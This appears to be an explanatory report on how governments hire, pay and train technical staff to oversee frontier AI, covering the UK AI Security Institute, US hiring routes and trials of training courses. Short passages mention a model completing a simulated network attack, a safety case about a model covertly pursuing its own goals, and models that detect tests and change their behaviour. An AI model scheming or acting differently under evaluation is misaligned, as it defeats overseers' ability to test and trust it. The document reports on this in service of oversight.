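# How governments build technical expertise to oversee AI: training, fellowships, secondments and permanent institutions

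## What governments need AI experts for, and when expertise lasts

Governments oversee AI systems and the companies that develop them by testing models, judging developers' claims about safety, setting standards and investigating incidents. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China.

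Governments increasingly need experts who can critically read the documents that AI laws generate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the EU's AI Act, with a 2025 code of practice that covers evaluations and the reporting of serious incidents; a framework act in South Korea; and California's SB 53, which sets transparency rules for developers' safety plans. According to the same report, some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research at all.

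### The work

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, including any dangerous abilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI built a simulated corporate network and a 32-step attack on it, which it thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Producing that result takes security engineers who can build the network and people who know how to get the most out of a model. Interpreting it also takes judgement, because the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system.

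A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on a single case, roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because that would take both awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human, and the model lacked the necessary abilities. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to write their own definition (losses above $1 billion, for instance). They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google. They then looked for examples of severe harm without stealth, and cited the faulty CrowdStrike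 update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in 2024 and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012. The Knight Capital loss falls below their own threshold, but the CrowdStrike crash is enough to call the argument into question. This kind of review is safety engineering more than machine learning, and few officials have training in either.

People who draft standards need to understand measurement and how quickly a measure can become outdated. Under some rules, models trained with more than a set amount of computing power receive closer attention. Developers can now also make a model more capable by using more computing power when it answers, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that this may undermine such thresholds. Drafters who don't follow the research are unlikely to anticipate changes like this.

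Investigating an incident is closer to forensics. The investigator has to know which version of the model was running and which logs to demand, and has to move quickly because the developer may update or withdraw the model. Court disputes over DNA software illustrate how detailed this work can be. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a program called FST whose source code became available only because a court ordered it. An audit of the code found that the program left out weakly informative parts of the DNA, an undocumented choice that later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

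Then there is the minister who wants an answer by morning. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 15 April two British ministers warned business leaders about it in an open letter, Kendall and Jarvis's *AI cyber threats* (2026), and rested the warning on AISI's own test. Nobody learns a field in eight days, so the adviser has to know it already and be able to put it in plain words without losing the caveats. Here one did get lost: the ministers passed on that the model was far better at attack than any AISI had assessed before, but not that the test network had no defenders. (Their advice, to get basic security right, holds up either way.)

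### Why developers know more, and why buying advice does not fix it

Economists use the term information asymmetry when one party knows things that matter to another but that the other cannot easily find out. AI developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how the model did on internal tests, and they publish only part of this. They also run internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in the law on these internal systems, in which a regulator needs facts about a model's training, abilities and uses to show that it has jurisdiction, but cannot compel those facts until it has shown jurisdiction. New York partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state.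 California's SB 53 has no such register.

More disclosure helps, but it can't replace expertise. Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI companies have and their challengers in court usually lack: access to models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. A law that orders a company to hand over its logs does not supply people who can understand them. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave much the same reason for founding AISI.

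One reason for governments to build their own expertise, rather than buy it from consultants, universities or AI companies, is that many of the people who know a system best have a stake in it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, makes this point about regulators in general, arguing that the expertise firms offer them is entangled with the firms' self-interest. When defendants in DNA cases asked to inspect the code of another program, TrueAllele, prosecutors could point to seven peer-reviewed validation studies, but the program's developer had written six of them and the seventh acknowledged his involvement. A California appeals court found the existing studies and testimony sufficient in 2015 and refused access. In 2021, a New Jersey court recognized the circularity of relying on the developer's own studies and granted it. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the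 parties fought over TrueAllele's code, and in 21 of them the court declined to order disclosure.

A government needs expertise of its own to make good use of even disinterested advice. The standard explanation comes from business research. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that a firm's success with outside knowledge depends on its ability to recognise what is valuable, take it in and put it to commercial use. This ability, which the paper calls absorptive capacity, depends mostly on what the firm already knows, because people learn by connecting new ideas to old ones. For example, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did. Brief exposure is not enough, and neither is a single "gatekeeper" who keeps up with outside knowledge if colleagues cannot follow the gatekeeper's explanations. Cohen and Levinthal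 therefore place the capacity in the links between people, not in any single person. A firm can hire or contract experts, but they still have to learn how the firm works and what it needs, which they can do only from inside it.

The theory also implies that a firm needs some absorptive capacity to recognise the value of having more. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, because it no longer notices the signs that it should. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". They tested their model on firms' research spending, so applying it to government is an analogy. If anything, the problem is worse for governments, because a firm that misreads a technology finds out when it loses sales, while a ministry that accepts a weak safety case may not find out until something goes wrong.

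### Three depths of skill

Not every official needs to be able to train a model. General awareness means knowing roughly what frontier models can do and which questions are in dispute. Officials with deeper skill can talk with specialists and judge their work, which the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call "interactional expertise". Those with the deepest skill can do the work themselves, which Collins and Evans call "contributory expertise". Collins himself gained interactional expertise by spending years among physicists who were searching for gravitational waves. He could discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he could not run the experiments or work through the mathematics.

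*Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a chart of the fuller scheme in their 2007 book, has several levels below interactional expertise. The lowest is knowledge that would fit on a beer mat, such as how a bishop moves, which is not enough to make anyone a chess player. Popular understanding goes deeper but suits only settled science. Reading specialist papers goes further still, though someone reading alone may miss what people in the field consider important. AI evaluation is not settled science, so general awareness is useful for knowing when to call an expert but is a poor basis for judging a developer's claims.

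Running an evaluation takes contributory expertise, while drafting a standard or briefing a minister mostly takes interactional expertise. Reviewing a safety case falls somewhere between the two. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did not list any step that involved testing the model, but they needed a working knowledge of how engineers in other industries argue about safety.

Collins and Evans looked at a dispute after the Chernobyl disaster between official scientists and sheep farmers in Cumbria, who knew things about their land that the scientists did not. They argue that two bodies of knowledge can be combined even if only one side is fluent in the other's, but then only that side can take responsibility for combining them. If an AI company employs people fluent in policy and the ministry employs nobody fluent in machine learning, the company combines the two.

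Fluency may not remain enough. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares frontier models with COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending for American courts. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and a reviewer with statistical training could check it if the owner opened it up. Some recent frontier models can detect tests and change their behaviour in response, and Rost argues that even full access to a model's internals and training logs does not solve this problem. If so, governments would need more people who can do the technical work themselves, and perhaps better tools. Rost rated only six oversight arrangements, without a second rater, and concedes that the pattern in the ratings may reflect weak institutions around the newest systems rather than the systems' abilities.

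### Five tests of lasting competence

Lasting competence is an organisation's ability, not just one person's, to keep doing a technical task well over years. Five tests help show whether a government has it.

| Test | What it asks | A sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of skill | Can the staff do the task, or judge someone else's work on it? | They publish an evaluation that they designed and ran themselves, with its limits |
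| Retention | Does the skill stay when people leave? | After the builder of a test has gone, colleagues run it on the next model |
| Independence | Can the experts reach conclusions that companies dislike? | They publish a finding that a developer disputes |
| Use in decisions | Does the work affect what the government does? | A dated decision, rule or ministerial letter cites it |
| Survival of political change | Does the work outlast the government that began it? | A year after new ministers arrive, the same task goes on with comparable staff and money |

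The tests can conflict. Many of the most skilled people work for AI companies, so a government that hires for depth may give up some independence. Retention depends on mundane matters. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, former AISI adviser Peter Wallich lists pay, rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance among the obstacles. He adds that clearance rules can keep experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing what they know in classified settings.

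Experts only partly control whether their work is used in decisions. *Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence*, a three-year evaluation of a programme of the same name for governments in low- and middle-income countries, found that politics, money and fragmented institutions kept evidence out of policy, as well as gaps in skill. A ministry can employ excellent experts and still not consult them. The April 2026 letter meets the test of use in decisions, but only as a first sign, because it is hard to know what the ministers would have written without AISI's result.

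### What the evidence can and cannot settle

Most evidence on how governments acquire expertise consists of case histories and fellowship programmes' surveys of their alumni. Randomised trials are rare, and two useful ones concern statistics and policy evaluation, not AI.

In July 2025 the UK government's Evaluation Task Force held a lottery among 118 civil servants for 63 places on a five-day course in teaching evaluation methods (*Evaluation Academy*, 2025). Those who got a place ended up about one point more confident on a five-point scale and with about eight more contacts across government, but their knowledge did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The Task Force's explanation is that they already knew a good deal. That is plausible, but the result is still a reason not to treat confidence as a measure of skill.

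*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) reports stronger results from a much more demanding course in Pakistan. The participants were "deputy ministers", career officials whom the state selects by examination. A lottery gave some of them a textbook on cause and effect and others a self-help book, and both groups then had lectures, graded essays and a workshop on their book. Four to six months later, the econometrics group scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in regular exams on research methods and public policy. In a decision exercise, the share of that group choosing a deworming programme over school computer labs rose from 40% to 80% after they read a summary of a trial that favoured deworming. The other group did not shift. Training can therefore change how officials use evidence, at least when it is intensive and counts towards their careers.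 It is unclear whether the effect lasts for years or carries over to a field as unsettled as AI.

Comparing participants with non-participants is harder when places aren't assigned by lottery. People who apply for a government fellowship already want to work in government, so a high share of alumni in public service may only reflect who applied (self-selection). Institutions that closed leave few reports and nobody to survey, which makes the survivors look typical (survivorship bias). Participant counts are easier to find but less informative. Wallich mentions AI training that reached over 400 civil servants, which indicates demand for the training rather than what they can now do. Trials can also lose their comparison group. The Task Force promised its control group the same course in November 2025, after which no untrained group remained. Case histories are the only evidence on political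 survival, because no one can randomise a change of government.

### The main mechanisms

Some governments start by changing their hiring rules so that ministries can recruit and pay specialists outside the normal grades. Short courses train officials and legislators who stay in their jobs. A fellowship brings in an outside expert for a fixed term, usually a year or two and often paid for by a third party, while a secondment brings in a company's employee who is expected to return. Permanent bodies now exist for AI, including AISI in Britain, a testing centre in the US Commerce Department and the EU AI Office. Other arrangements have longer records. Technology assessment offices analyse a technology's likely effects for a legislature without lobbying for a policy, and chief scientific advisers bring outside evidence into a government's decisions. Aviation, nuclear and digital agencies keep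 their own technical staff.

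## Hiring and keeping technical specialists

To run its own evaluations, a government needs to employ people who can build them. Ordinary civil service rules hinder this at almost every step, so Britain and the United States have both made special rules for AI staff.

### Why specialists are hard to hire

Pay is the best-known obstacle. Civil services set salaries by grade, and grades depend mostly on seniority and management responsibility, so a gifted engineer who manages nobody gets a low grade. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force told President Biden in its 2024 progress report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, that the US government cannot match private pay for technical roles. In December 2025 the AI testing centre at NIST, the US Commerce Department's national standards institute, advertised a research scientist post at $120,579 to $195,200 a year (NIST, *Apply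 on USAJobs*). AISI's top advertised salary in September 2026 was £145,000.

Salaries alone understate the pay gap, because many AI experts also hold shares or options in their employers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the US government could bring in experts during a crisis, points out that such holdings can breach federal conflict-of-interest rules. Few people will want to sell their holdings to work in government for a few months.

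Slow hiring is another obstacle. The people AISI wanted to recruit were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI found that even fast-track hiring routes in the United States routinely take three to six months. Hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to tell a strong candidate from a weak one, which slows hiring further.

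Nationality and clearance rules shrink the pool of candidates. The American testing centre required its research scientist to be a US citizen, yet non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that US universities awarded in 2022. Only citizens can get the clearances that much crisis work requires. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest level can take more than a year. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the rules on past drug use may put off candidates, especially those from Silicon Valley.

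AISI has more freedom to hire from abroad. It can recruit people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, although non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Security vetting still depends on how long someone has lived in the UK. The careers page gives two or more years as the usual minimum for the middle levels of clearance and ten for the highest, while an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, asks for five. AISI can therefore recruit a researcher from abroad but be unable to show them some of the material the job concerns, which is the problem Wallich described.

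Specialists keep receiving rival offers after they join. The Commission calls AISI's candidates some of the most heavily recruited people in their fields, and AISI's careers page carries endorsements from a former chief scientist and a former research director. To compete with company pay, AISI can offer access to unreleased models from several developers, freedom to publish, and direct contact with the prime minister's office.

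### How AISI got around open competition

British law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, a regulator independent of the government, enforces this and can make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. The Commission's *Exceptions* page lists ten kinds, including temporary appointments and secondments. Departments can make many temporary appointments on their own authority, but they need the Commission's approval in advance for a fixed term of more than two years and for any appointment at director level or on a director's salary. The salary condition affects AISI because a research engineer there can earn as much as a director.

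AISI took the problem to the Commission in 2024. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), made the business case that the team's goal was urgent and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. AISI also tightened its selection process, giving each candidate several technical and behavioural interviews.

In response, the Commission piloted a "class approval", which lets a department make a set number of exceptional appointments under fixed conditions without first naming the people it will appoint. (A "bulk approval" covers people the department has already named.) AISI's conditions limited the types of role and specified how it had to assess people. AISI reported on each use, and the Commission checked that it had kept to the conditions. Based on that record, the Commission first widened the pilot and then raised DSIT's allowance. Other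 organisations now have class approvals too. The Commission issued ten in the year to March 2025 (Civil Service Commission annual report, 2025).

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI recruits whom the department reported between April and October 2025. They include the head of testing, the head of alignment, the chief information security officer and several research engineers. All 15 have temporary 24-month appointments, so a good part of AISI's senior technical staff will reach the end of their terms in 2027 unless AISI extends the appointments or makes them permanent.

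The Commission can approve terms longer than two years. It gave the Ministry of Defence a class approval for secondments of up to five years, to train Australians for a submarine programme. In 2024–25 departments made 233 requests to keep people below director level for more than two years or past an agreed term, and the Commission turned down four. Another exception lets a department make temporary staff permanent if the Commission approves a fair, merit-based process for assessing them. The Commission considered 39 such cases that year. But these exceptions take paperwork and planning, and the specialist has to be willing to wait for the outcome while companies are making offers.

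### The technical talent allowance

Exceptions solve the problem of speed. For pay, AISI splits a technical salary into a base and a "technical talent allowance". The allowance arrives in the monthly pay packet like any other salary, and staff can spend it as they like. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement for researchers who attack models' safeguards, closed on 30 September 2026 and gave these rates:

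| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance makes up almost half of total pay. The split matters most for pensions, because AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary and nothing on the allowance. At level 7, the contribution is about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the same rate applied to the whole salary. This is still generous, but it may not matter much to a 28-year-old comparing offers.

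### The American routes

US agencies normally advertise a job and then rate and rank the applicants. Direct-hire authority lets them skip that second step. After President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, granted this authority for AI posts in six occupations, including computer scientist and data scientist. About 30% of AI-related job announcements then used it. The Department of Homeland Security used it to recruit for a planned AI Corps of 50 people.

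Excepted-service appointments fill posts outside the competitive hiring system. OPM can create new types of these appointments without congressional approval, and it did so for temporary staff on urgent AI work. Several older types also suit specialists, as does a separate power to appoint experts and consultants.

| Route | Who it suits | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Excepted service for AI work | Temporary staff carrying out the 2023 order | Four years |
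| Excepted service for fellowships and industry exchanges | Outside practitioners | Four years |
| Excepted service for academics | University faculty | 130 working days a year |
| Excepted service for a critical need | Anyone, at short notice | 30 days, renewable once |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone, including company staff | Two years if more than half-time, none if occasional |

Pay on these routes is less flexible than the terms. People in the excepted service generally go on the standard federal pay scale. OPM's help with AI salaries in 2024 was mainly guidance on incentives that agencies could already use. An expert or consultant can earn no more than the top base rate of that scale, about $163,000 in 2025, and may not do work that the agency's regular employees do. Experts can, however, waive their government pay and may then keep drawing a salary from an outside employer. This brings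 a highly paid specialist into government at almost no cost, but it weakens independence, since the employer could be an AI company.

### The federal hiring drive and what became of it

The 2023 order also began a recruitment campaign, the National AI Talent Surge. The government's technology fellowships and similar programmes received almost four times as many AI applications as in earlier rounds. By the end of March 2024 the government had hired at least 172 people into "AI and AI-enabling" roles, a category that included lawyers, product managers and recruiters. More than 150 of them were hired directly into agencies. Outside the Defense Department, agencies planned to add over 500 more people by September 2025 and said they needed a further 350. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* puts the total for the campaign's first year at around 250.

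Bennett (2025) reported in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* that the new administration had quickly forced out most of these experts. Angelica Quirarte, an official who had helped hire about 250 AI experts, estimated that about 10% remained, or some 25 people. This is one person's estimate, and she had resigned 23 days into the new administration, but several other former officials also told Bennett that most had gone.

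The government had hired these people in ways that made them easy to remove. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) dismissed thousands of staff who were on probation or fixed terms, as most recent technology recruits were. Almost everyone in the Talent Surge had joined within the previous 18 months. Others lost their jobs when DOGE absorbed the U.S. Digital Service and Musk closed 18F, a government software team. An established team also loses people in a purge like this, but its longer-serving staff have stronger protection and can carry on the work.

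The loss to AI oversight was probably smaller than it appears from the numbers. In Bennett's examples, the recruits shortened waits for Social Security, simplified tax filing and helped veterans track their medical care. These are government uses of AI, and someone good at them may never have tested a frontier model.

The rest of the federal technology workforce shrank as well. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reports that 19,519 technology employees left between 20 January and 31 December 2025, for a net loss of 17,228. That implies agencies hired about 2,300 people, roughly one for every eight or nine who left. Only about 450 were laid off. The others retired, resigned or took a buyout, though many of them say threats of layoffs or a toxic workplace drove them out. Pay can't have been the main reason so many left so suddenly, since federal salaries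 had lagged behind industry for years. The departures stalled the overhaul of a public health system that tracks diseases such as tuberculosis.

By the end of 2025 the same administration was recruiting again through Tech Force, a programme that aimed to place 1,000 early-career technologists in agencies for two years. It narrowed the pay gap by offering salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, compared with a starting salary of $86,000 in the U.S. Digital Corps, an older programme for the same age group, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). It did less to speed up hiring. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wanted the first group at work by the end of March 2026, according to Fortune (2025). In late May the programme's director said it had hired about 200 people, of whom about ten had started, FedScoop (2026) reported. By 18 November it had 500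 engineers, half its original goal, according to Alder's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

Kupor has said he expects many Tech Force members to leave for industry after two years, but also wants technical talent to be "resident in government long term", according to OPM. One programme seems unlikely to do both unless a fair number of members move into permanent jobs. The Digital Corps led to a permanent federal job, but had not taken in a class since President Trump returned to office. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would give Tech Force members a faster route to permanent posts. The bill was still new as of mid-November 2026.

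### The arithmetic of turnover

How much does length of stay matter? In a steady state, when as many people join each year as leave, headcount equals hires per year multiplied by the average stay in years. New staff need time to learn the job, so the number of useful posts is lower:

useful posts = hires per year × (average stay − learning time)

Suppose an institute hires 20 people a year, and each needs four months to learn the job. If they stay one year, the institute has 20 people on the payroll but the equivalent of about 13 trained staff (20 × 8/12). If they stay three years, it has 60 people on the payroll and the equivalent of about 53 trained staff (20 × 32/12). To get the equivalent of 53 trained staff from one-year stays, it would have to hire 80 people a year, in a field where recruiting 20 is hard.

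Part of that gain comes from paying three times as many people. With the payroll fixed at 60 people, one-year stays give 40 useful posts and three-year stays give 53, a third more. The larger saving is in recruitment, which falls from 60 hires a year to 20.

Gaps between hires make short stays worse. Suppose each post stands empty for four months while the institute finds a successor, which is within the American range for fast-track hiring. With one-year stays, someone competent fills the post for 8 months in every 16, or 50% of the time. This rises to 71% with two-year stays, like those of AISI's 15 recruits, and 80% with three-year stays. Most of the improvement comes from the second year, so a government that can't keep people for a decade still gains a good deal by keeping them for two or three years.

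The formula treats everyone who has learned the job as equally good at it and omits the time colleagues spend teaching during those four months. It also assumes a steady state, and the federal government was far from one in 2025.

The Institute for Law & AI argues against keeping hundreds of specialists on permanent staff. Competitive salaries would cost too much, it says, and pay ceilings probably rule them out anyway, while the most current knowledge is in the companies and laboratories doing the research. For emergencies it would prefer a reserve corps of outside experts whom the government has already vetted and cleared and can call up within days. This makes sense for a crisis that needs 50 specialists for three weeks. Those specialists would have no time to learn the job on assignment, so the proposal includes regular joint exercises. But a reserve can't test every new frontier model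 as it comes out, because that routine work needs staff all year.

### Fairness and resentment

Open competition is meant to stop ministers and managers from giving public jobs to people they already know. Every exception weakens that protection, and special pay lets some officials earn far more than colleagues on the same grade.

The Commission replies that it has kept the protections that matter. Its chief executive, Kate Owen, denies that the arrangement with AISI involved "lowering standards", and the Commission points to the limits on types of role, the interviews, its own monitoring and the publication of higher-paid appointments. AISI also advertises jobs on a public website, so outsiders can apply, and puts candidates through as many as six stages. Exceptions are a small part of civil service recruitment, accounting for 4,498 of 60,544 appointments, or about 7%, in 2024–25.

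Still, this is a regulator's account of its own pilot, and the regulator approved, in full or in part, 453 of the 461 requests for exceptions it considered that year. After public interest in some appointments that followed the 2024 election, it reviewed the exceptions that departments had made on their own authority in July and August 2024. It was largely satisfied, but found that some appointments lacked a full justification and some departments seemed to have no central record of their exceptions. When it followed up in December 2025, only about half of all organisations had fully adopted its recommendations. Its audits also found departments that had paid above the threshold without asking first. AISI's arrangement looks tighter, with conditions agreed in advance and a report on each appointment.

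The safeguards do nothing about resentment over pay, because they govern who gets a job, not what colleagues earn. In early 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Grants Manager* post offered £54,415 to £64,995. A level 5 researcher's base salary falls within that range, but the allowance raises the researcher's total to at least £105,000. The August advertisement for a programme manager had the same pay table as the research posts, even though the job does not require a machine learning researcher, so it may be hard to explain to staff why some of them get the allowance and others don't. It is not known whether any of this has led people to leave AISI.

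Resentment can also lead to passive resistance. A commentary from the think tank Brookings on AI in US agencies suggests that permanent staff who dislike a new system can wait until the fixed-term technologists leave. If so, short terms reduce retention and also make agencies less likely to use experts' work in decisions.

In the United States, the greater worry is political loyalty. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, had taken part in discussions about rebuilding the workforce and wanted recruits who shared the president's agenda. Max Stier, who heads the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, told reporters he feared loyalists would replace neutral experts. Britain's exceptions go through a regulator independent of the government, while OPM, whose director the president appoints and can dismiss, grants the American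 ones.

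## Short courses for officials and legislators

Governments can also train the people they already employ. Short courses are quick to set up because they need no new contracts or pay exceptions. It is much less clear that they teach anyone to check an AI developer's claims.

### Four designs

Since 2022 Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has brought congressional staff to California for an AI boot camp. It drew 24 staffers in its first year, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, with the parties almost evenly represented, according to LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers*. The 2026 programme ran for three days and had 15 sessions, all but one an hour long, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Subjects included chips, energy, health care, schools, robots and national security. One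 session covered making AI safe and robust, and another covered governance. The agenda also lists two laboratory visits and three evening events, but no test or assignment. Staffers probably leave with only a general awareness of the main disputes and whom to call about them, though that helps when they have to draft a bill.

The US AI Training Act, which became law in October 2022, requires the government to offer AI training to officials who buy technology. FedScoop's *Federal workforce AI training bill lands on president's desk* reported before the signing that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, would have a year to set up a ten-year programme. The course must introduce how AI works and how to reduce its risks, and OMB must update it at least every two years, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. The act itself (US Congress, *117th Congress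 Public Law 207*, 2022) requires OMB to measure participation and collect feedback, but neither would show whether a buyer can spot a weak claim in a vendor's bid.

In autumn 2024 OMB and the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, ran an eight-week AI training series open to all government employees. GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) reports that more than 12,000 people registered and average satisfaction was 94%. The series had separate tracks for buyers, managers and people who wanted some technical grounding, and even the technical track assumed no prior knowledge, according to a page of research notes, *GSA AI Training Series Content* (2026). A year after the series, an opinion piece in Nextgov/FCW, *What federal buyers need to succeed with AI-enabled procurement* (2025), found little evidence that a significant share of federal buyers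 was getting such training. In October 2026 the only upcoming event on GSA's *Events and training* page was a hackathon for building AI agents.

Imperial College London's *Imperial AI Policy Fellowship Programme* is a nine-month course that senior civil servants take while keeping their jobs. It requires four days in person, at least five meetings with an academic mentor, and a final written piece, which can be as short as a blog post. The lectures introduce language models, AI risks and security, and hardware to people with no programming background. Each fellow also works on a problem from their own department. One official from the energy ministry wrote an internal paper with an Imperial academic on AI systems that can explain their outputs.

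The AI Accelerator, run by the UK's Government Digital Service, is smaller and more in-depth. It retrains data analysts as data scientists, and data scientists and engineers as machine learning engineers. In its first year, 49 people graduated, according to the UK government's *One year of AI Accelerator* (2026). The second cohort, 25 people from 17 public bodies, finished with group projects on topics such as chatbots and language models. Departments can now pay for their own cohorts, and Northern Ireland's statistics agency was the first to do so. This is the only one of the four designs that aims to train people to do technical work themselves, but that work is building AI for government rather than overseeing it.

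### Using AI and overseeing it

Most AI training for officials teaches them to use AI, for example to summarise a consultation, or to build AI tools, such as the one that produces the summary. Oversight takes a different skill, judging what another organisation says about its own system.

Britain's largest recent effort, "AI for All", invited every civil servant to learn the basics between October 2025 and February 2026. The government ran it because only 28% of them felt confident using AI at work (UK Civil Service, *One Big Thing AI for All is live*, 2025). It also wanted officials to look for ways to streamline their own jobs (Markson, *All civil servants to get AI training*, 2025). The tax authority, HMRC, had meanwhile trained over a third of its staff on Microsoft's Copilot assistant (National Technology News, *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training*).

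There seems to be no published breakdown of what governments spend on each kind of course, but the number of people who take each kind gives a rough idea of the spending.

| Course | People | What it mainly teaches |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC's Copilot training, to December 2025 | 25,549 | Using AI |
| US government series, 2024 | Over 12,000 registered | Buying, managing and understanding AI |
| AI Accelerator, first year | 49 graduates | Building AI |
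| Stanford boot camp, 2024 | 27 | General understanding, for lawmaking |
| Imperial fellowship, 2025 | 20 | Adopting AI, with some governance |

None of these courses is mainly about oversight. Even at Imperial College London, only a few of the 23 fellows it lists hold jobs close to oversight. They include the head of AI regulation at the medicines regulator, AISI's head of national security partnering and a diplomat whose team studies the security risks of new technologies. Most of the others run data, digital or policy teams.

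The two kinds of course overlap, though. An engineer who has built a chatbot and watched it fail will be harder to mislead about someone else's chatbot. Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* describes a session the 2025 Imperial fellows also had on how to tell whether a government AI tool works. Officials should, for instance, record how long a task takes before they introduce the tool, and use random assignment where they can. They should ask staff how long a task took last week, not how much time the tool saved, because people estimate time savings badly. The same skepticism about convenient numbers is useful when a company reports how safe its model is.

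### What the trials found

The econometrics course in Pakistan produced the largest effects of any trial on training policymakers, in large part because of the work officials had to do. Mehmood and colleagues ran it with the academy that trains the roughly 200 candidates selected each year from some 15,000. Live teaching lasted only about an hour and a half, but beforehand each official had to read a whole book and write two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising every chapter and one applying the lessons to the job. The workshop counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements, academy results partly determine officials' postings, and the best essay in each group won a $150 voucher.

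The training made the officials more selective about data as well as keener on it. They were willing to spend 300% more public money than the self-help group on a randomised trial of deworming, but about a third less on a simple comparison of schools with and without deworming. Their demand for senior officials' advice did not change. The gains were similar regardless of officials' mathematical ability or whether they had asked for the self-help book.

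In slides from 2023, Mehmood and colleagues add that a year after the course, the trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for policies backed by randomised trials, and recommended three times as much money for them. They recommended no more than before for policies without such evidence. The effect is remarkably large for one book and two essays, but it comes from 190 people in one country, and Mehmood and colleagues call for replication in their paper. Data had been collected for a second trial, with 230 tax officers, but there were no results when the slides came out.

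A much lighter intervention, a 45-minute talk, changed policy in some Brazilian municipalities. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors due at a national convention to a talk that explained what an impact evaluation is and presented research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. The researchers surveyed municipal officials 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were sending such letters, and attending the talk raised the chance of doing so by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the average gain across everyone invited was about four points.

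In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested an alternative to a course. They randomly split 96 US congressional offices into two groups. Staff in one group discussed their needs with a trained go-between, who then matched them with researchers on child and family policy. The other group received publicly available research material. About six months later, the matched offices valued research 7% more for understanding issues, but no more for making specific decisions or winning arguments. About 23% more of the matched offices had introduced a bill containing research language, such as a reference to a study or a call for one.

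The attitude result is fragile because only one of three measures changed, and its p-value was 0.04, just under the usual cut-off. The result on bills is more interesting because it concerns what offices did, but it can't show that the bills were any better, since an office can cite a study it has misread. Crowley and Scott (2023), in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, focus instead on whether bills that mention research fare better in Congress.

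They report that the kind of research a bill mentions matters, not only whether it mentions any, so a simple count is a crude measure.

### What carries over to AI

The material taught in these trials was well established. Textbook econometrics changes slowly, and several studies of tax letters had reached the same conclusion. A Brazilian mayor needed to learn only one finding, and the policy based on it was cheap. AI oversight has few findings that are as well established, and its policies are rarely as easy to adopt as sending a letter.

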